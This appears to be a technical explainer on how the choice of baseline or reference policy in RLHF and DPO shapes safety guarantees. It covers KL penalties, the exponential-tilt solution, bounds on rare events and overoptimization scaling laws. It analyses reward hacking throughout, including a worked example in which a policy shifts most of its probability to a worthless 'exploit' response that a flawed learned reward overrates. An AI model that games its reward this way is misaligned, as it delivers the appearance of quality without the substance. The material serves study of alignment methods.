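# The baseline policy in alignment training: how the choice of reference shapes what guarantees mean

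## What a baseline policy is and where it enters alignment training

A baseline policy, in the training of language models, is any policy that researchers compare the model they are training with, or try to keep it close to. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and it means a rule that gives every available action a probability. For a language model, the actions are responses to a prompt. Alignment training shifts those probabilities towards responses that people prefer. When researchers claim that the shift is safe, they nearly always mean that the trained model has not moved far from some baseline, or does not do much worse than it, so the value of the claim depends on which baseline they chose.

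### From text predictor to trained policy

Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1* describes how a language model generates text. The model works on tokens, which are chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. It builds a response by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the complete response, so the model defines π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x. Theorists mostly ignore individual tokens after that. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats a whole response as a single action, which is reasonable because nothing outside the model intervenes between one token and the next. The set of actions is then finite but enormous.

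A model that has just been trained on web text tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

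The first step of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers continue next-token prediction, but only on examples that pair a question with a good answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that training InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, took about 10,000 of these examples. The resulting SFT model is the usual starting point for later training and therefore the usual candidate for a baseline.

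Example answers are a clumsy way to convey that one acceptable answer is better than another. Labellers do that by comparison: they see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, and many such preference pairs make up a dataset. To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a true reward r* and the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

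P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. If one answer has reward 0.7 and another 0.4, the predicted chance that people choose the first is about 57%. Rewards of 10.7 and 10.4 give the same 57%. In general, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward "scale-free" for this reason, which is not quite right, because multiplying the rewards by ten would raise the 57% to 95%. So comparisons can in principle establish how far apart the rewards of two responses are, but not what either reward is.

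Bradley-Terry also idealises people by assuming one underlying reward, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi point out that human preferences contain such cycles, and that annotators differ from one another. Most of the theory in this area still assumes the model.

Nobody observes r*, so developers fit a substitute, the learned reward r̂, by searching for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The data don't determine the additive constant, so theorists sometimes fix it by assumption. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), for example, requires the parameters of its reward function to sum to zero. In practice r̂ is a neural network, usually a further-trained copy of the SFT model.

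In the reinforcement learning stage, which comes next, the policy answers prompts, the learned reward scores the answers, and an optimiser raises the probability of answers that scored well. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT went through it once. By 2026, Lambert reports, leading models go through many rounds of training, so "the model before reinforcement learning" may no longer refer to one obvious model.

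### An example with four responses

Real response sets are far too large to inspect, so suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. Three, called plain, helpful and excellent, are honest attempts of increasing quality. The fourth, called exploit, is worthless to the person asking but has a surface feature that raises its learned reward.

| Response | Probability before training | True reward r* | Learned reward r̂ |
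|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| helpful | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| excellent | 0.099 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| exploit | 0.001 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

J(π) denotes the expected true reward of a policy π, the average of r* over its responses. The untrained policy in the second column has J = 0.60 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.099 × 1.0 + 0.001 × 0.0 = 0.549. Averaging the learned reward instead gives 0.552. The two averages nearly agree, even though the learned reward is badly wrong about one of the four responses, because this policy produces that response, the exploit, only once in a thousand tries. A hundred preference pairs drawn from the policy would probably contain no exploit. This example is simplified. A real learned reward is slightly wrong about nearly every response, and real exploits occur in groups of related responses.

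### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Let π_ref be the untrained policy in the table. The density ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is the probability of a response after training divided by its probability before training. A policy trained to always give the excellent response would have a density ratio of 1 / 0.099, or about 10.1, for that response and zero for the other three.

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) condenses these ratios into one number:

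KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y drawn from π.

For the always-excellent policy, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 10.1, about 2.31. KL divergence averages over responses from the policy named first, so the order matters. It is called reverse KL when the trained policy comes first and forward KL when the reference policy does. Forward KL is infinite in this case because the reference policy often gives the plain response and the trained policy never does. Practitioners also say "KL distance", but Lambert notes that the term is colloquial because the quantity does not meet the formal definition of a distance. Song and colleagues stress that estimating reverse KL requires fresh responses from the model in training, while estimating forward KL requires only responses from the reference policy.

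Reverse KL is what most RLHF training uses as a brake. Developers look for the policy that maximises

(average of r̂ over responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref. The reason for a brake is overoptimization: the learned reward is least reliable on responses unlike those the labellers saw, and an optimiser left to itself will find them. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which reweights the reference policy according to the learned reward.

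### Four roles and one overworked model

The policy in that penalty is the reference policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls it a "fixed baseline" and describes it as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. During training, it computes a probability for each response the trained model generates, but generates none itself. Each computation still requires a full pass through a large network.

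Subtraction brings in a baseline of another kind. Some training objectives are pessimistic, meaning that they judge each candidate policy by the least favourable reward function that the data still allow. With preference data this runs into trouble at once. For any reward function that fits the comparisons, the same function minus five fits equally well and makes every policy look five points worse. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, therefore score a candidate by a difference,

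(average of r over responses from π) − (average of r over responses from π_base),

and the unknown constant cancels. Their objective also contains a KL penalty towards π_ref, and π_base need not be the same policy. In their experiments it is the distribution of the responses that labellers preferred. For any one reward function the subtracted term is just a number, with no influence on which policy comes out best. It has an effect only because the pessimistic objective lets the reward function vary.

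The data distribution, μ, is the distribution that the labelled responses came from. Song and colleagues observe that some earlier papers assume μ equals π_ref and others do not. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. In practice, developers may collect responses from whatever models they have running. Even when the two distributions match, a finite dataset may not include every response the reference policy could produce. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, a, b and c, where the dataset contains only one comparison, in which a beats b. The reference policy gives c a probability of 10%, but no labeller has judged it. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, one of the policies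 that best fit this dataset puts half its probability on c, the worst of the three.

A comparator, finally, takes no part in training. It is the policy π* that a theorem says the trained policy π̂ will nearly match, and the theorem bounds the performance gap

J(π*) − J(π̂).

Authors choose very different baseline policies. Zhu and colleagues use the optimal policy under the true reward, while Huang, Zhan and colleagues allow "any comparator policy of interest". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest baseline here. It measures the shortfall from the highest reward that any rule from prompts to responses could earn, whether or not a network of the given design could represent that rule.

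One SFT model can easily fill all four roles by generating the pairs, anchoring the penalty, supplying the subtracted reward and serving as the policy to beat. The notation then obscures the differences between the roles, as does the vocabulary. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use "reference" for what Liu and colleagues call the baseline. Both groups introduce it because comparisons measure only differences.

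| Work | Anchors the penalty | Subtracted | Source of the data | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | π_ref | π_base, "baseline policy" | μ_D | any policy within reach of π_ref |
| Zhan and colleagues | none | μ_ref, "reference" | μ₀ and μ₁, one for each side of a pair | "target policy" |
| Song and colleagues | π_ref | none | μ | optimal policy |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | π_ref | none | π_ref | any policy of interest |

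Liu and colleagues write π_ref where they should write π_base when they restate their objective for a proof. Some reinforcement learning algorithms subtract an average reward from each score, and that average is also called a baseline, though it isn't a policy.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) assigns the roles to different policies. In one theorem, for rewards of 0 or 1, the reference policy changes every round and a separate "behavior" policy supplies the data. A third policy, the initial one, limits the comparator, whose chance of success on each prompt may be at most a fixed multiple of the initial policy's. One allowed comparator draws K responses from the initial policy and keeps the best. The multiple is then K, since K tries can raise the chance of success at most K-fold. Under the theorem's conditions, a single response from the final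 model does nearly as well as this procedure.

### Why "safe" means "relative to something"

Suppose training makes the example model always give the helpful response, so that J(π̂) = 0.7. The gap is 0.549 − 0.7 = −0.151, an improvement, when the comparator is the reference policy. It is 0.3, a large shortfall, when the comparator is the always-excellent policy. A proof that the gap is at most 0.1 therefore guarantees a true reward of at least 0.449 with the reference policy as comparator and at least 0.9 with the always-excellent policy.

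Theorists state results this way because preference data leave a constant in the reward undetermined for every prompt, so no number of comparisons can show that J(π̂) itself is above some acceptable level. The constant cancels in the difference between two policies. A proof that training is safe therefore shows that the trained policy falls short of a named alternative by at most a stated amount of true reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe one such guarantee, under which the trained policy is never much worse than π_ref. If π_ref already gives dangerous advice on some prompts, a trained model that gives the same advice still satisfies the guarantee.

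The measure of performance can itself include a baseline. Song and colleagues define J as expected true reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy loses points for diverging from π_ref, however good its responses are. The always-helpful policy has a KL divergence of about 1.20 from the reference. At β = 0.1 its penalised score is 0.58, above the reference policy's 0.549, but at β = 1 it is −0.50, far below. Liu and colleagues use the penalty in their algorithm but measure performance without it. If a theorem guarantees only a small gap in penalised score, the gap in true reward can be larger by up to β times the comparator's own divergence from π_ref.

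## What a KL penalty towards a reference policy does and does not guarantee

The exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty lets us calculate what the penalty prevents. This depends heavily on how often the reference policy already produces the unwanted behavior.

### The best policy under the penalty

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

F(π) = (average of r̂(y) over responses y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

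Now build a new policy, π_β, by multiplying every reference probability by exp(r̂(y)/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of r̂ in the objective and the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

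F(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_β. So π_β is the one best policy, with a score of β log Z. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt, and Lambert derives it by much the same steps. Some developers cap the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) point out in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that when the cap binds, the solution is again a tilt, with β set by the cap.

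The density ratio of a response after ideal training is exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. A response with probability zero under the reference policy therefore keeps probability zero, whatever its reward. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, adds that if the learned reward always lies between −B and B, every density ratio lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). The zero-probability guarantee offers little protection in practice, because a language model gives every token some probability and so rules out hardly any response. The lower limit on the density ratio also means that a finite negative reward can make a bad response rarer but never remove it.

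The upper limit is the worrying one because β is in the denominator of an exponent. If one response has a learned reward 2 points higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 7.4 at β = 1, by 786 at β = 0.3 and by 485 million at β = 0.1.

### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating multiplies each prior probability by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r̂/β) is the evidence and π_β is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from a posterior that can't be sampled directly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence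 of states. The weight β sets how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likens a strong penalty to a modest update, and a very weak one to taking the reward as absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, a failure they call distribution collapse. A perfect reward function wouldn't help, because a model that can only write its single best sentence is still a poor language model. They also distinguish two ways training can go wrong: the posterior may be a bad target, or the optimiser may fail to reach a good one. A better optimiser fixes only the second problem and makes the first worse.

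Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing β. Their language of updating on evidence can also mislead. Updating is reasonable when the evidence is sound, but the formula also treats errors in the learned reward as evidence and gives them full weight.

### The four responses again

The table shows the effect of the tilt in the example with the plain, helpful, excellent and exploit responses. In the last column, the reference policy gives the exploit a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and the difference is added to the probability of the plain response. KL divergence is measured in nats, using natural logarithms.

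| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.3, rarer exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.600 | 0.501 | 0.075 | 0.279 |
| helpful | 0.300 | 0.338 | 0.103 | 0.379 |
| excellent | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.340 |
| exploit | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.730 | 0.003 |
| Expected true reward | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.194 | 0.716 |
| Expected learned reward | 0.552 | 0.621 | 2.384 | 0.724 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.04 | 4.54 | 0.31 |

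At β = 1, training raises true reward a little. Lowering β raises it slightly further, to a peak of about 0.60 near β = 0.7. By β = 0.3, the exploit has 73% of the probability and true reward has dropped to 0.194, far below its value before training. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds were 99 to 1 for the excellent response over the exploit, the evidence favoured the exploit by 786 to 1, and the posterior odds are about 8 to 1 for the exploit. The optimiser is working correctly, since this policy scores 2.384 − 0.3 × 4.54 = 1.02 on the penalised objective, while the untrained policy scores 0.55.

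When only the baseline changes, making the exploit rarer, the same learned reward and the same β give a true reward of 0.716 at a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats. This also means that β alone does not determine how far a model will move. Phan and colleagues found the same in a test with eight possible outputs, where they held the reference policy, the reward range and the strength of the tilt fixed and changed only which outputs scored well. The KL divergence was small when high rewards fell on common outputs and much larger when they fell on rare ones.

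However, the protection gained by making the exploit rarer disappears quickly as β falls. The exploit becomes more likely than the excellent response once β is below 2 / ln 99 (about 0.44) in the original example and below 2 / ln 99,000 (about 0.17) in the modified one. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of only about 2.5. At β = 0.15, even the rarer exploit takes 80% of the probability, and true reward falls to 0.17.

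### How far a KL budget limits rare events

These figures depend on invented rewards, but a more general limit holds for any reward. Let A be any set of responses, such as all those that contain dangerous advice. Suppose the reference policy produces a response in A with probability p, the trained policy does so with probability q, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ε.

Sort the responses into two bins, those in A and those outside it. Throwing away detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the divergence between the binned distributions is no larger than the original (the data-processing inequality):

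q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε.

Expanding the logarithms turns the left side into three pieces: q ln(1/p), then (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)), and finally q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The middle piece is never negative. The last is never below −ln 2, its value when q is one half. Hence q ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ ε, or

q ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves a more general result that reduces to this bound for a single event.

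For a budget of 5 nats, the bound is 0.82 if p is one in a thousand and 0.41 if p is one in a million, so a model that almost never did the harmful thing could do it often without exceeding the budget. The bound is nearly tight in both cases. A policy that scales up the probability of every response in A by one factor and scales down all the others by another reaches 0.80 and 0.41 at exactly 5 nats. In the example at β = 0.3, the bound for the exploit at 4.54 nats is 0.76, and the same kind of policy reaches 0.73.

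The bound depends on p only through its logarithm, so reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a million only halves the bound. A 5-nat budget holds an event to 1% only if the reference policy gives it a probability of about 10⁻²²⁰ or less. Individual strings can be that improbable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used an automated search to find token sequences that a reward model scored highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. Producing that string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. But dangerous advice can take countless forms, and p is the sum of all their probabilities, so a KL budget protects poorly against this kind of behaviour, even though it protects well against a particular piece of gibberish.

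A tighter KL budget limits useful changes to the model as well as harmful ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the two-bin inequality to correct solutions of mathematical problems to find the least KL divergence needed to move a model from one success rate to another. Going from one in a thousand to 80% requires at least 5.0 nats. This minimum is the same whether the event is a correct proof or an exploit, so a budget large enough for a rare skill to become routine is also large enough for an equally rare harm to become routine.

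Small KL budgets do give real guarantees. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL divergence to differences in probability, limits any fall in average reward to √(KL/2). For the β = 1 policy, at 0.04 nats, that limit is 0.14. From 2 nats upwards the limit is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. For small budgets, solving the two-bin inequality directly also gives a tighter bound than the simpler formula, where the ln 2 term dominates. At ε = 0, the simpler formula allows a one-in-a-thousand event to reach 10%, even though its probability can't change. At 0.1 nats, the direct calculation allows it to reach 3.7%, which is still 37 times its starting rate.

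Developers usually report KL divergence averaged over prompts. The result of Gerchinovitz and colleagues covers this case. The average probability of harm obeys the same bound, computed from the average KL and the average baseline probability. This bound does not necessarily hold for individual prompts, because an average of 0.05 nats is compatible with 5 nats on one prompt in every hundred and no change on the rest.

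### The overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its baseline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each smaller model.

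Plotted against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Writing d for that square root, they found that their reinforcement learning runs fitted

R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where R is the gain in gold reward and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so their peaks came later and higher. More preference data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect: policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

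Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all their runs, so these curves don't show that the penalty works. When they did vary it, a larger penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. Its effect on gold reward resembled that of stopping training early. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings, and their algorithm already limited each policy's movement away from a recent version of itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly says that, in practice, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold. The experiment supports tracking distance from the starting policy much more than it supports using a penalty to limit that distance.

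KL divergence from the reference policy is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimised or how much its behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for a comparable amount of optimisation. In best-of-N sampling, the model drafts N responses and the reward model picks one. They also warned that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter behaviour with little KL divergence, as the bound on rare events would suggest.

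Later researchers have mostly confirmed the shape and tried to explain it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The square root is simple to explain when rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, the tilt raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2·KL). Korbak and colleagues had listed the square-root pattern among the things their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

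Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution and ask how much any policy could gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K. The KL budget limits the gain to at most σ√(2K). The data limit it to at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p here means the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no basis for choosing among the others. They also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the lower of the two limits.

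In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, a 500-fold increase in labelling, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would only roughly double the useful budget and raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this rule over that range with learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As in the 2022 study, a gold model stood in for humans, this time with 70 billion parameters. The best gold reward grew with √log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest model without label noise. Log M fit almost as well there, and slightly better once they added label noise, but √log M predicted significantly better for the two larger models with clean labels. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

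### When errors have heavy tails

That explanation depends heavily on the normal distribution, which makes extreme rewards very rare. Kwa and colleagues study the case where they are less rare. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, true reward plus error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Their main theorem is that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0, some policy has an expected learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

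The proof raises the total probability of all responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these responses scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). For heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 10. With t = 10,000, the new policy picks from the extreme responses one time in a thousand and gains about 15 points of learned reward, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With t at a million, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would level off near 10 nats.

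If true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has nearly the same average true reward as the reference. Learned reward can therefore grow without limit while true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The tilt formula also fails when U is heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no best policy.

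The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and that true reward might rise as well. They are more pessimistic about setups that cap KL or steer it to a target value, where they expect an optimiser to gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its reward has a maximum, and the result matters only if that maximum is very large.

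They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The string with a log-probability of −1,340 would also bring little benefit, since using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the signs. This stretches the extremes and preserves the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the trained model's score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. It held up much better under Rényi penalties,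 which weight large density ratios more heavily.

Kwa and colleagues state a reassuring theorem for light tails, but it also requires V and X to be independent. If V has no upper limit, true reward under the best policy then grows without limit as β falls to zero. exp((V + X)/β) splits into one factor for V and another for X, so under independence the tilt raises true reward just as it would if there were no error. For this to work at every β, both tails must shrink faster than any exponential, which the theorem does not require. An error with a tail like e^(−t) counts as light by their definition but makes Z infinite once β is 1 or less.

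Real reward models are likely to violate the independence condition, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They use such a violation to reconcile light-tailed reward models with the falling curves of Gao and colleagues, since the features that earn undeserved reward may be ones that people dislike. The theorem can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In one of their counterexamples, the error varies widely when true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Selecting for ever higher learned reward then picks responses from that band, and true reward levels off at 1 (though they give the limit as 0). In the four-response example, learned reward never exceeds 3, so it has no heavy tail, but one large error on the worthless response was enough to reduce the policy's true reward by almost two thirds at β = 0.3.

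## The fine-tuned starting model as the reference policy

Developers nearly always use the SFT model as the reference policy, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in their account of RLHF in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

### Why the SFT model became the default

Developers use the SFT model as the reference partly because it already writes grammatical answers to questions, so a penalty for moving away from it discourages nonsense. The model is also already available, because training starts from it. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so developers can compute the reference probabilities once in advance, as Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. And in the original recipe, labellers compared responses that the SFT model had written, so the learned reward is most reliable close to that model.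 This last reason doesn't apply to several of the experiments below, which keep the SFT model as the reference but use a public dataset of responses from other models.

The tilt formula shows what else the trained model inherits. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves

π_β(y₁) / π_β(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)) / β).

If two responses have the same learned reward, their relative odds stay exactly the same as in the SFT model. Training therefore preserves anything that labellers did not notice or care about, such as a recurring phrase, a typical length, or a wrong date in an otherwise good answer. Developers partly want this, since it also preserves useful habits that the preference data do not cover.

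Errors can survive even when labellers notice them, too. Suppose the SFT model answers a question wrongly 95% of the time and correctly 5% of the time. Just to become as likely as the wrong answer, the correct answer needs a reward advantage of β ln 19, which is 0.29 at β = 0.1 and 2.9 at β = 1. If the SFT model gives the correct answer only once in a million tries, the advantage has to be nearly five times as large.

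### How DPO puts the reference inside the loss

RLHF applies the reference policy through a penalty, whereas DPO makes it part of the definition of reward. The derivation starts from the rearranged tilt formula, r̂(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. In the Bradley-Terry difference between two rewards, β log Z cancels. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

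−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward of a response. It measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable. In the example with four responses, at β = 1, the ideal policy raises the probability of the excellent response from 0.099 to 0.150 and lowers that of the plain one from 0.600 to 0.501. The implicit rewards are about 0.42 and −0.18, with the correct order and the correct difference between them, but the model still gives the plain response more than three times as often as the excellent one. The excellent response becomes the more likely of the two only when β falls below about 0.33.

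In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study how often training overturns such an ordering. They measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Let c = log(π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)), which is positive when the reference policy ranks the pair wrongly. They prove that the trained policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc).

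This follows because the quantity inside σ equals β times the policy's own log ratio, plus βc. The result matters because c can be large. Probabilities multiply over every token, so the log probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by tens of nats. The loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, it must fall to about 0.29 to correct an error of 11 nats, and to about 0.007 to correct one of 50 nats.

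Even perfect training would leave some of the reference policy's ranking errors. If a share α of raters prefer y_w, the ideal policy multiplies the reference odds by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). When three raters in four agree and β is 0.1, this corrects errors of up to 11 nats in the reference log-odds. Chen and colleagues used the formula to estimate the ranking accuracy that several public models could have reached, and the median estimates ranged from 93% to 99%. The models' measured accuracy was 40% to 42%. Some of the shortfall is due to length, because longer responses have lower probabilities and people often prefer them. Correcting for length raised the measured accuracy to only 53% or 54%.

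They then trained three models on a public dataset of human preferences and tracked individual pairs. In the run they describe most fully, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily, but when it was lowest on held-out data, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly.

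Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, so this defect may be less serious than it sounds. A model can become better at telling good answers from bad ones in a dataset while its own writing gets worse. They also measured win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a competing one. Both measures rose while the model's weights were close to their starting values, but further away, ranking accuracy kept rising and win rate fell.

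### How tightly to hold the model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the default of using the SFT model as the reference policy. They started with two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, now several generations old, one derived from Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, from Llama 2. They trained on 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each instruction, written by different language models. The best answer became the preferred response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with answers GPT-4 wrote. The score is a win rate in per cent, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

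| β | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu score | Tulu ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 0.435 | 8.50 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.462 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.704 | degenerate | 0.680 |

Earlier projects had trained both models with β = 0.1, which turned out to be too high. But performance drops sharply just below the best value. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered Mistral's score by nearly four points, and at 0.005 Tulu no longer produced usable text. The value that was best for Mistral took Tulu below its starting score. So a developer can't safely copy β from one model to another, even with the same data and training recipe.

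Ranking accuracy behaved as Chen and colleagues' work would suggest. Both SFT models started below 50%, and accuracy kept rising as β fell, even at the values where the answers got worse.

To see what went wrong, Liu, Liu and Cohan compared the probabilities of individual tokens before and after training. DPO changed a few of them drastically, and more so at lower β. Among common tokens, it most strongly suppressed the marker that ends a response, which helps explain why a weaker penalty also produced longer answers. The penalty applies to a response as a whole, so it allows very large changes to a few tokens.

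### Training without a reference

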